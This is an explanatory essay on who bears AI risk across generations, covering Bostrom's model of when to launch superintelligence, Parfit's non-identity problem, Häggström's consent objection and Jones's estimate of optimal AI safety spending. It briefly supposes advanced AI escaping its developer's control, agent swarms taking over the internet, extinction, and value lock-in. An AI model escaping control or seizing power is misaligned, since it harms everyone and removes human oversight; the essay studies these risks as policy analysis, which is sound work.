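# Who bears AI risk across time, and whether future generations need institutional representation

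## Two kinds of conflict over AI risk

Advanced artificial intelligence could harm people alive today, people born long after them, or both. Most of what philosophers, economists and lawyers have written about what one generation owes the next concerns pollution, natural resources, public debt or nuclear waste, where most of the people who benefit die before the burdens arrive. Several governments have appointed officials to speak for people not yet born, and the same idea now comes up in discussions of AI. Whether such officials are a good way to address AI risk depends on who would be harmed and when.

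### Delaying a model by one year

Suppose a company has built an AI model far more capable than any before it. The model might cure diseases that doctors cannot yet treat, but it might also escape the company's control. The company can release it now or hold it back for a year to make it safer.

Old and seriously ill people lose most if the company waits. Disease, ageing and other misfortunes kill 170,000 people a day, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. That is about 62 million a year. Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, a frontier AI company (one that builds the most capable general models), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A healthy twenty-year-old, by contrast, will almost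 certainly survive a year's wait and may live with the result for six decades, so a safer model is worth more to her than an early one.

A company that delays a model gives up revenue and perhaps its lead. Anthropic made a much smaller version of this choice in November 2026, when it put off training its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes Amodei describing the delay as very substantial in a race where American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A full year's delay would probably hand the lead to a rival. During that year, the wider public would go without the model's services but avoid any cyberattacks and job losses it would have caused. People not yet born would lose almost nothing, because any cures the model makes possible would be available by the time they are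 born. They would benefit from any reduction in the chance that humanity dies out before then.

A rough calculation shows when these interests diverge. If the year of safety work lowers the probability of human extinction by *r*, waiting saves on average *r* × 8 billion of the roughly 8 billion people alive today. Waiting also forgoes saving at most 62 million people, and that many only if the model would have prevented every death that year. At that upper limit, the lives saved and lost are equal when *r* is 62 million divided by 8 billion, or roughly 0.8 percentage points.

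- If the year cuts the risk by two points, waiting saves 160 million expected lives against a cost of at most 62 million. People alive now, taken together, want the company to wait, and so would anyone speaking for the unborn.
- If the year cuts the risk by a tenth of a point, waiting saves 8 million expected lives and may cost up to 62 million. People alive now may do better with immediate release, while future people still do better with delay.

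Only the tenth-of-a-point case can contain an intergenerational conflict, that is, a choice that is better for people alive now and worse for future generations, or the reverse. Both cases contain a present-day conflict, a choice that benefits some people alive now at the expense of others alive now: the patient who will not last the year wants the model today whatever the twenty-year-old thinks. (Counting heads is crude, and Bostrom's own model of when to launch counts years of life instead.)

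How much a delay helps future generations also depends on what everyone else does. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing down but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. If rivals continue at full speed, a single company's delay may leave *r* close to zero, in which case it would shift profits to other firms and do little for the unborn.

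### Children are present people

The United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) defines future generations as "all those generations that do not yet exist". By this definition, a five-year-old belongs to the present generations, although she will live with the consequences of AI far longer than the people now making decisions about it. *Duties to the future through an intergenerational equity lens* (2024), by the UN High-Level Committee on Programmes, makes the same distinction and adds that young people should not have to carry the burden of advocating for their descendants.

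The distinction between living children and unborn people has practical consequences, though not everyone draws it. *Democracy and Future Generations*, an essay by the political philosopher Iñigo González-Ricoy for the blog of the American Philosophical Association, counts children among future generations. But the five-year-old will be here whichever way the company decides, so its choice can make her life better or worse in the ordinary sense. She has parents who vote, and within a few years she can complain on her own behalf. If delay helps her at the expense of her great-grandfather, the conflict is between two living people, and both have a standing in ordinary politics that unborn people lack.

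The UN committee also holds that there is "no trade-off" between meeting present needs and taking account of future ones. That is plausible for schooling or nutrition, since children who eat and learn well tend to leave more to later generations. But it isn't true in general, because the tenth-of-a-point case above requires a choice between present and future needs.

### Which lives count, and how much

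The choice depends on an old dispute in moral philosophy. On the person-affecting view, only the interests of people who exist, or who will exist whatever we choose, count. On the impersonal view, the good of all possible future lives counts, including lives that will exist only if we make a particular choice. Jan Narveson, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes in *The Nonidentity Problem*, expressed the person-affecting idea by saying that morality favours "making people happy" and is neutral about "making happy people".

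If the delay cuts risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, someone who holds the person-affecting view has a case for releasing the model now. Someone who holds the impersonal view would wait, because even that small a cut raises the chance that every life that might follow will exist. If the delay cuts risk by two points, both would wait. So a person can ignore the unborn completely and still favour a great deal of caution.

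Both views have problems. The best-known impersonal theory is that we should maximise total wellbeing. This implies that a huge population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller, flourishing one. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion, and most philosophers still find it hard to accept.

The person-affecting view runs into the non-identity problem, in which a choice that also changes who is born seems to wrong nobody in particular. Parfit illustrated this in *Energy Policy and the Further Future* with two cases. In the first, a lazy technician fails to check a tank of nuclear waste, and two centuries later a leak kills and injures thousands. The same people would have been born had he done his job, so he has clearly harmed them. In the second, a community chooses a risky energy policy because it raises living standards for two centuries,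 after which a similar catastrophe follows. That policy changes whom people marry and when they conceive. Parfit pointed out that the British miners' strike of 1974 changed the timing of thousands of conceptions by closing television down an hour early. After two centuries, everyone alive owes their existence to the risky policy. If their lives are worth living despite the disaster, the policy seems to have been worse for none of them.

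Powerful AI would change work, wealth and daily life far more than ending the evening's television early would, so the puzzle applies fully to anyone born a century after its release. Parfit answered, "I deny that wrongs require victims." He was inclined to think the objection to the risky policy just as strong as the objection to the technician. Others defend the person-affecting idea by arguing that a choice can harm someone without leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been. González-Ricoy mentions another option, giving rights to future persons as a class, whoever they turn out to be.

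If later lives count, the next question is how much. Discounting means giving a benefit or harm less weight the later it comes. At 5 percent a year, an effect next year counts about 16,000 times as much as the same effect in 200 years. The rate also matters for extinction. If every future year of human life has the same value, then at 5 percent an endless future is worth only about twenty times as much as one year today. An official who applied that rate could agree in principle that unborn people count and still find that they hardly change the total.

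In a companion chapter, Parfit rejected the practice. Nobody proposes to care less about distant harms "at a rate of n percent per yard", and Parfit thought distance in time was no better a reason. People usually have in mind that later harms tend to be less certain, or that later people tend to be richer. For example, if radiation leaks in 400 years, medicine may have found a remedy by then. That makes deaths from the leak less likely, but it does not make a death matter less if one occurs. Parfit advised estimating the likelihood directly instead of discounting for time.

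### How AI differs from nuclear waste and climate change

Much of the thinking about future generations starts from Parfit's risky energy policy, which makes life slightly better for two centuries and then causes a catastrophe, long after everyone who chose it has died. Climate change fits this pattern less closely because it already harms people now living, but the largest benefits of cutting emissions today still go to people who come later, while people living now pay for the cuts. In both cases the living have a selfish reason to do too little.

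The benefits and dangers of AI may both arrive within the next few decades, if the people building it are right about the dates. Amodei estimates that curing most major diseases will take five to ten years, and the danger may come sooner. In September 2026 he warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" (TechRadar, *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*). In Bostrom's scenarios, AI that matches human abilities across the board arrives somewhere between now and twenty years from now. Even a 5 percent discount rate leaves a harm ten years away with about three-fifths of its weight, so discounting reduces the weight of a catastrophe in the 2030s far less than that of a leak two centuries away, which it nearly erases.

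Much here depends on the dates, which are disputed. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that maps the arguments people give about AI risk, includes the argument that if the danger is centuries away, present action will probably not affect it, later people will be better placed to deal with it, and harms already happening should come first. This reasoning is sound if the danger is that distant, but AI would then again resemble nuclear waste, a problem that the living can leave to others without suffering the consequences themselves. The developers' own dates imply that people alive now would face the danger too.

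### Three kinds of harm

The kind of conflict depends on the kind of harm. Some harms from AI, such as cyberattacks, fraud and lost jobs, affect people now or will within a few years. These harms create conflicts between people alive today, some of whom gain while others lose. They affect later generations mainly through what those generations inherit, as when a family loses its income and cannot pay for its children's education.

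A catastrophe that killed everyone would also prevent all future lives. Human extinction is the extreme form of existential risk, which also includes the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority, emphasize the lives that would never happen. But people don't need to care about the far future to object to dying. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, rejects the case for haste as abhorrent, and among his concerns is his own chance of reaching 65 before AI kills him.

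*The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic analysis, starts from the observation that people who care about their children have a reason to provide for the future despite their own mortality, since the children will enjoy what the parents save. Extinction removes that reason, because the children die too. The paper concludes that, on standard economic assumptions, people who come to believe in a higher extinction risk should care less about the future, and so have less incentive to prevent extinction.

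Present and future people therefore mostly share an interest in preventing this kind of harm. Their interests conflict only when a small reduction in risk would mean losing many present lives. The likelihood of the catastrophe is contested. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that if the leading arguments for extinction by AI are weak, there is less reason to prioritize the far future over poverty, global health and climate change.

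Lock-in creates a different kind of conflict. A government or a company might use AI to entrench its rule, or to fix one generation's values in the systems that run courts, armies and schools, so firmly that later people cannot realistically change them. Both recklessness and excessive caution could produce this. Bostrom lists, among the ways a pause on AI could go wrong, the building of a strong control apparatus to enforce it, which might push the future in a totalitarian direction. The founders of such an order and many of their subjects may live very well under it, while the people who would most want to change it have not been born. The non-identity problem applies here too, since those born under the arrangement would probably not have existed without it. Of the harms from AI, lock-in most closely resembles Parfit's risky policy.

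Democracies are a doubtful safeguard here because unborn people cannot vote and, as González-Ricoy argues, governments that depend on today's voters tend to prefer policies that bring benefits soon. This is the usual argument for offices like those that Israel, Hungary and Wales created to represent future generations. González-Ricoy's essay also gives the main evidence on the other side, which is that democracies still do better than autocracies for future generations in forest protection, public finances and early education.

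## When to launch superintelligence: Nick Bostrom's calculation

The opening example compared the lives lost and saved by a one-year delay. Bostrom makes much the same comparison in years of life for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. He takes the person-affecting view throughout, so only people alive today count. He had planned to analyse the impersonal view too, but left it for a later paper that he says he may never write.

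Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. If he refuses, the disease will kill him. This differs from Russian roulette, to which critics often compare AI development, because a roulette player who puts down the gun is no longer in danger. Without superintelligence, nearly everyone alive today will be dead within a century, unless medicine changes a great deal by some other route.

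### Launching now or never

Bostrom's first model allows only two options, launching immediately or never launching. He subtracts the median age (a little over 30) from global life expectancy (about 73) to estimate that the average person alive has about 40 years left. He supposes that a successful launch would bring medicine good enough to hold everyone's yearly risk of death at roughly 0.07 percent, that of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, people would live about 1,400 years on average. He assumes that a failed launch would kill everyone immediately.

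If the chance of failure is x, launching gives people (1 − x) × 1,400 years on average. That is more than 40 years whenever x is below about 97 percent.

The 97 percent limit depends largely on the assumption that a successful launch would raise average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. If it raised the average only to 60 years, people would gain from launching as long as the risk was below 33 percent, or below 67 percent if those years were also twice as good as life now. So even if superintelligence did not end ageing, the same reasoning would still favor launching at a nearly one-in-three risk of killing everyone.

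### Waiting for a safer launch

The more realistic choice is when to launch, because safety research may lower the risk in the meantime. Bostrom gives everyone the same chance of dying in any year: 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent, before launch, and 1 in 1,400 after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe at launch falls by a fixed proportion each year. At 10 percent a year, a risk of 20 percent falls to 18 percent after one year and 16.2 percent after two. If the launch happens at time t, expected remaining life is

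E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P(t)) / m₁

where m₀ is 1/40, m₁ is 1/1,400 and P(t) is the risk of catastrophe at time t. The first term counts the years people live while they wait. The second multiplies the chance of surviving the wait by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow.

Calculus gives the date that makes E(t) largest. Rearranged, Bostrom's solution is to launch as soon as the risk has fallen to

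P* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls (0.105 for a drop of 10 percent a year). The threshold is about 19 percent if the risk falls by 10 percent a year, 3.4 percent if it falls by 50 percent a year, and 69 percent if it falls by only 1 percent a year.

A rough calculation helps explain the 19 percent. If the risk today is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting removes two percentage points of risk. But 2.5 people in every hundred die during that year, and four-fifths of them, or two people in every hundred, would have survived an immediate launch. The gain and the loss almost cancel, so the best wait is only eight months.

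Bostrom then adds three refinements, one on top of another. The table gives some of Bostrom's results for the best waiting time.

| Risk today | Yearly fall in risk | Basic model | Adding 3% discounting | Adding life twice as good after launch | Adding diminishing value of extra years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 6.8 months | 7.5 months | none | 4.4 months |
| 20% | 10% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | none | 1.1 years |
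| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% | 1% | none | 29.1 years | none | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |

Discounting favours the careless choice about nuclear waste, but in Bostrom's model it favours caution, because the danger is immediate and most of the reward is centuries away. At 3 percent a year, the 1,400 years are worth only about 33 years of life today, and the ordinary 40 years are worth about 18. With those figures, the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice drops from 97 percent to 44 percent. The 97 percent figure therefore holds only if people care as much about a year of life in the fourth millennium as about next year.

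If life after a successful launch is twice as good, the limit rises again to about 72 percent. The last refinement accounts for most people valuing the next ten years of life more than ten years added to the end of a very long one. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. He takes a moderate value for this caution from health economics, which lowers the limit to about 61 percent.

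In all these versions, the longest waits occur when the risk starts high and falls slowly but steadily. A long wait is unnecessary if the risk falls quickly, and waiting doesn't help if the risk doesn't fall. Even in the refined model, the risk can still be large at the best launch date. If it starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is when the risk is still 20.6 percent.

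### A short pause once the system exists

Bostrom doubts that safety research progresses at a steady rate. Until the system is built, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors, but afterwards they can test the system itself under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He therefore supposes a burst of progress once the system exists, with the risk falling at a rate of 70 percent a year for 0.3 years, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for five more years, and 2 percent a year from then on.

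In Bostrom's calculation, if superintelligence were ready today, the best pause before launch would be zero for a starting risk of 1 percent, 3.6 months for 5 percent, 1.3 years for 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years for 80 percent.

These answers come almost directly from the assumptions. The first stage lasts 0.3 years (3.6 months), the second ends after 1.3 years, and the third after 6.3. In each case, the best time to launch is when Bostrom assumes safety research slows down. He chose the rates for illustration rather than measuring them, so the advice to pause briefly is only as reliable as the guess that the burst of rapid safety progress will be brief. Even after the recommended 1.3 years, a system that starts at 20 percent risk still has a risk of more than 10 percent.

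The same model can favour building the system sooner. Suppose the system is ten years away, today's risk is 20 percent, and safety improves by only 5 percent a year until the system exists. If people could speed up development at will, the best plan would be to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 8.7 years early. Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

In another version of the calculation, researchers test the system as they go, and each test fails with a probability equal to the true risk. The decision-maker can then launch early after a run of passes and hold back after failures. If the system is five years away and safety improves by 10 percent a year until it arrives, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to about 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people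 in charge will let the results change their decision.

In the other, ordinary medicine improves before the launch. If death rates had already dropped to those of a healthy twenty-year-old, and people discounted the future at 1.5 percent instead of 3, the best pause for a system with a 50 percent risk would rise from 1.3 years to 14.9. A reader of the version on LessWrong complained that the paper never estimates how likely such medical progress is, although the launch date depends heavily on it. Replying to a similar comment, Bostrom agreed that advances in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the best wait, but said that progress had been slow.

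Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading company using some of its lead for extra precautions, as Anthropic did on a small scale with its six-week delay. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he also estimates that current leads are a few months. A company with a three-month lead can't take a 1.3-year pause alone, so even the pause that would be best for people alive today may require governments or rivals to cooperate. He worries more about government moratoriums, which could last too long or push the work into military programmes.

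### Bostrom's opposite conclusion in 2003

Bostrom strongly favored safety over speed when he counted everyone who might ever live. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many people could exist if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own. With 10 billion people around each of its 10 trillion stars, the total is 10²³ people. Every second of delay in settling it loses more than 10 trillion possible lives.

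Bostrom advised utilitarians to minimise existential risk rather than hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, and one percent of a billion years is ten million years. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible should therefore accept a delay of over ten million years to cut existential risk by a single percentage point. Any delay that people could realistically cause is far shorter.

Bostrom had already said in the same paper that a person-affecting utilitarian would have to weigh the two goals differently. If nobody alive today will live to see the settlement of space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them. Bostrom thought it would then be a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease, very important but not more important than everything else. If some people alive today might live that long, they have reason to want the technology quickly, and must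 weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe. The 2026 paper quantifies this second case. It is consistent with the earlier paper because the two calculations include different people.

The impersonal view doesn't favour waiting forever either. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) pointed out that a world without superintelligence remains exposed to other dangers that superintelligence could have averted. Someone who counts all future lives should therefore stop waiting once another year of safety work would reduce the risk of launch by less than that year's risk of extinction from other causes. Binder also found that publishing a safety technique can raise the overall risk. A selfish developer may accept more risk than is good for humanity, and the technique can make launching just attractive enough for that developer to go ahead.

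### How much safety a year of delay must buy

Counting each person as one life shows how much the two views differ. In the opening example, a year's delay led to at most 62 million deaths among people now alive, and it made up for those deaths if it cut the risk of catastrophe by roughly 0.8 percentage points. With a more accurate population figure of 8.3 billion, the required cut is about 0.75 points. It is smaller if the risk starts high, because some of those who die waiting would have died in the launch anyway. At a starting risk of 20 percent, it is 0.6 points.

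Now suppose that a trillion more people will be born if humanity survives. That is a tiny number beside the 10²³ of *Astronomical Waste*. The year's deaths are the same, but a catastrophe now costs about 1,008 billion lives, and the necessary reduction falls to about 0.006 percentage points. This gives three ranges:

- If a year of delay cuts the risk by more than 0.75 points, people alive today gain from it overall, and so do future generations.
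- If it cuts the risk by between 0.006 and 0.75 points, people alive today lose overall and future generations gain. This is the range of intergenerational conflict.
- If it cuts the risk by less than 0.006 points, launching comes out ahead even with the trillion included.

Living people and future generations would benefit from different launch dates in a wide range of cases. Suppose the risk is 5 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Delaying launch by a year would cut the risk by half a percentage point. Among people alive today, the delay would save about 42 million expected lives but cost up to 59 million. Among a trillion future people, it would save 5 billion. If the risk kept falling at that rate, people alive today would do best to launch when it reached about 7 percent, while someone who also counted the trillion future people would wait until it reached 0.06 percent. That would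 take about 45 more years, and by then many of the people who would have gained from the earlier launch would be dead.

Binder's point raises the lower end of the range. If the world faces a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year from causes that superintelligence would remove, then to help the unborn, a year of delay must cut the launch risk by slightly more than 0.1 percentage points, about seventeen times the 0.006. People who put the yearly risk from pandemics and nuclear war near 1 percent would find almost no conflict between generations over when to launch.

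Bostrom's model also assumes too high a death rate for the near term. It uses 2.5 percent a year, but 62 million deaths among 8.3 billion people is a rate of 0.75 percent. A constant yearly risk of 1 in 40 is the simplest way to give people an average of 40 more years, but most people die old, so the deaths come later than the model places them. For a delay of a few years, the model therefore overstates the loss about threefold. With 0.75 percent in the basic formula, the best wait for an AI risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year is about eleven years instead of eight months. (The true figure is a little lower, because today's population will die faster as it ages.) This weakens the case for hurrying, even for readers who care only about the living.

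### Old and young, sick and healthy

Bostrom notes that the best launch date for the living population as a whole is not the best for everyone in it. His basic model implies that someone with a one-in-ten chance of dying this year would rather launch now than next year if the risk of catastrophe from launching is below about 48 percent and falling by a tenth each year. The healthy twenty-year-old in the opening example has no such reason to hurry, because her yearly risk of death is already as low as Bostrom expects it to be after a successful launch.

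Quality of life matters too, because people whose lives are poor or painful have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than comfortable, secure people should. He finds that this also holds for poor countries, even though their populations are younger. Their youth narrows the gap in remaining years of life but doesn't close it, since life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries.

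Many theories of justice give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. This extra weight makes the best launch date even earlier, because the people who gain most from an earlier launch are also the worst off now. Bostrom then asks whether old people count as badly off, which depends on how one measures fortune in life.

If people count as worse off when they have few years left, the old get extra weight and the launch comes sooner, but if they count as worse off when they have lived few years so far, the young get the extra weight. Bostrom rejects the second measure with an example. A ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old will both die of a genetic condition at thirty unless they get a drug that would let them live to fifty, and there is only one dose. He thinks it implausible that the ten-year-old has the stronger claim because he has lived less so far. Bostrom prefers to compare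 whole lifespans. In rich countries this also gives the young somewhat less weight, since decades of medical progress should let them live longer than people now around eighty.

Bostrom's "full cup" measure would help the young most. On this view, it is bad to die before about seventy, but living much longer adds little. An early launch would then offer the old little and put the young at risk of missing their seventy years, so the best date would be much later. Bostrom argues that people find this view plausible because old age today brings illness and loneliness, which successful superintelligence would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients over eighty, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but weaker evidence about fairness, because someone can value her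 ninetieth year highly and still think that a child's tenth should come first.

People also care about each other. A grandmother whose own interest lies in an early launch may want a later one for her grandchildren's sake. Bostrom replies that young people love their parents and grandparents too, and may accept an earlier launch for them, so the two kinds of concern roughly cancel. He adds that giving extra weight to the badly off would slightly favour delay, since the old people who get that weight mostly care about someone younger. But the concerns can cancel only among the living. The grandmother may also care about great-grandchildren who have not been born, and they cannot care about her in return. Concern for unborn descendants therefore favours a later launch, and no opposing concern offsets it.

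Bostrom also raises the possibility that the people who control the launch will always be neither very old nor very sick. Each group of leaders would then have its own reasons to wait, and when the chosen date arrived, a new group might postpone the launch again. He thinks competition would probably prevent this unless a single company or an international body controlled the timing.

### What people actually want

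Häggström objects that Bostrom's model leaves out most of what people care about. He thinks that if you asked an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to a thousand, they would probably react with disbelief at the question rather than answer 95, 20 or even 1 percent. Someone could insist that such people misunderstand their own interests, but Häggström calls that paternalism and rejects it when it would mean accepting a large chance that everyone dies. His own preferences include the welfare of future generations, which the calculation omits.

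On the forum, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar complaint. He argued that ordinary people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand, and that a count of healthy years includes none of this. Bostrom conceded that people have such preferences. He referred Kulveit to his discussion of care for family, suggested that AI could help people understand the world better, and said that the wish for the world to continue belonged in the impersonal analysis he had not done. But people alive now have that wish, so leaving it out is a significant gap in a model of their interests.

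It is unclear how strongly people wish for humanity to continue. One commenter asked how a politician would react if everyone became infertile but lived out a happy life. On a strict person-affecting view this would be no great loss, but the commenter was confident that practically any politician would call it a catastrophe. Against this, another commenter cited falling birth rates, weak action on climate change, and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the plainest way, did not judge human extinction uniquely bad. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on current citizens than on distant ones, and leave their successors large debts. He is probably right that governments behave more like his model than like *Astronomical Waste*. But what governments do under pressure from today's voters is a poor guide to what they ought to do, and advocates for future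 generations want to correct that behaviour.

The commenter who proposed the infertility test also argued that if people in some past century had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on a slim hope of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago. This argument is less decisive than it looks, because past generations had no technology with a serious chance of ending ageing. Under the model, gambling would have made sense only if they badly overestimated their chances. Still, people do overestimate such chances, and the mistake would be just as fatal today.

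### Consent

Häggström's second objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) argues that nobody should take such a risk on behalf of others without their informed agreement. Häggström accepts that requiring consent from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, which he thinks may be too much to demand, so he asks instead for consent from a solid majority of the world's population.

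Bostrom comes closest to answering in a forum reply to Kulveit, who had objected that the surgery comparison ignores the patient's own wishes. Bostrom said that a patient makes the final decision but may still want someone to work out the odds, and that one can work out the odds for AI regardless of who ought to decide. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't address Häggström's main worry that a few company leaders might read the calculation and act on it without asking anyone.

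A majority vote would not settle every conflict, though. Most people alive are neither old nor gravely ill, so the majority could choose a delay that the dying would refuse. Häggström could answer that launching would impose a new danger on people who had rejected it, while delay would only leave the sick with the illness they already have. Ethicists have long disputed whether that difference matters. Bostrom's model gives it no weight, since it counts the years lost in the same way whether a person dies from cancer or from AI. A world referendum would protect unborn people only as far as living voters cared about them.

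### Whether the paper recommends haste

Bostrom states that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He writes that nobody can simply choose a launch date, and that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. On the forum, he said he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, or as the view he would endorse all things considered. He thinks it is one of several views a reasonable person might take into account, and therefore worth working out on its own.

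His critics don't think this is enough. Häggström accuses him of preparing to disown the recommendation whenever someone objects to it. He also holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis first and leaving the other for a future that may never come. Commenters noted that the paper often drops its own qualification, as when it calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding for whom. They have a point. The disclaimers are explicit, but a policymaker who remembers only the surgery and harbour analogies will come away with advice that ignores everyone not yet born.

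Häggström's unease about Bostrom's numbers is long-standing and does not depend on which side they favour. In a 2016 book, he worried that politicians might take literally Bostrom's earlier claim that, on the impersonal view, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives.

### A small concession to the future

One reader tested how much the conclusions depend on ignoring the unborn. The reader rebuilt the basic model from the paper's appendix, finding one wrong entry in Bostrom's table, and then supposed that people would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, people who consider only themselves do best by waiting eight months, which gives them an average of 1,120 years of life. Giving up a tenth of that leaves 1,008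 years and allows a wait of eleven years, which lowers the risk at launch from about 19 percent to about 6 percent. Every waiting time in Bostrom's basic table grew by at least four years, including those where the original answer was to launch immediately.

The 10 percent loss is an average, and people would not share it equally. In Bostrom's model about a quarter of the people alive today would die during those eleven years, though at the real death rate somewhat under a tenth would. They would lose nearly everything a successful launch could have given them. A healthy twenty-year-old would almost certainly survive the wait and then face a much safer launch, so her expected lifespan would rise from about 1,140 years to about 1,310. In this example the delay benefits the young as well as the unborn, but harms the old and the sick.

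## How much to spend on AI safety: Charles Jones's calculation

Delaying a launch leads to deaths among the living, so their interests often conflict with those of the unborn in Bostrom's model. Spending on safety research only reduces how much the living can consume. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates what share of its income a society should spend on this research. He assumes that companies will build AI in any case, and his main results give future generations no weight.

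### The value of a statistical life

Jones starts from the dollar value that American regulators put on a small reduction in people's risk of dying, which they use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe two ways to estimate this value. Researchers can ask people what they would pay for such a reduction, or they can look at what people pay for smoke alarms and bike helmets and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs.

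If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. That $10 million is called the value of a statistical life, and it is not the amount any one person would pay to escape certain death.

If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States (about $85,000). If the danger arrives in the next ten to twenty years, spreading that amount over the period comes to 5 to 10 percent of income a year. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, though he concedes that there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount.

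### The formula

Willingness to pay is only part of the answer, because the money also has to work. Jones's rule is to keep spending until the last dollar does as much good through safety as it would through ordinary consumption. This gives

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where s is the share of income that goes to safety and 1 − s is the share left to consume. On the right, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, δ is the risk of extinction, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 each a year, so a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of consumption.

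Jones starts with deliberately low values. He assumes that a 1 percent increase in spending would cut the risk by 0.01 percent, from 1 percent to 0.9999 percent. Then 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so people should spend about 1.8 percent of GDP on safety.

Jones's full model specifies how much spending reduces the risk. The baseline case assumes a one-time 1 percent risk of extinction ten years from now. No amount of spending can remove more than half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

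The jump from 1.8 to 15.8 percent comes entirely from the effectiveness of spending, since the other two factors are smaller in the full model. There, 1 percent more spending cuts the risk by about 0.275 percent of its level, some 27 times as much as in the rough version. Jones measured neither effectiveness figure. He calls the rough version's figure plausible and derives the full model's from the middle of a wide range.

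Jones then ran the model 10 million times, drawing the risk from between 0 and 2 percent and the other uncertain values from similarly broad ranges. The average answer was 8.1 percent of GDP. In 65 percent of the runs it was at least 1 percent, and in 33 percent it was zero. Fewer than 2 percent of the runs fell in between, so the model almost never recommends a token budget. (The 65 percent is not the probability that large spending is right, because it depends on the ranges Jones chose.)

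Optimal spending is zero when even the first dollar does less good than it would if people consumed it. With every other value at its baseline, this happens if the risk is below about 0.24 percent, or if money could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half.

One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to an article by Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school. In slides for a talk on his essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones calls spending $100 billion easy to justify and suggests funding it with a tax on AI chips. He also argues there that AI's large benefits will arrive slowly, because the tasks that are hardest to automate hold back progress, while the harms can come quickly. If so, people alive today have a stronger reason to pay for safety, since they would face the danger before they got most of the benefits.

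### Trading extinction risk for growth

Jones had earlier considered whether people should use such a technology at all. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year while it runs, but each year brings a 1 percent chance that it kills everyone. People should keep it running until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, the ratio of the growth rate to the risk. For the average American today, a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

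The time it takes to get from six to ten depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. Consumption must then rise 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a total risk of one in three.

Many economists think extra consumption loses value faster. With their usual risk-aversion coefficient of 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, and infinite wealth would make the average American only a sixth better off. People should then stop using the AI after four and a half years, when consumption has risen 57 percent and the total risk has reached 4 percent. With a coefficient of 3, they should stop at a total risk of 2 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, people in the model should never switch the AI on.

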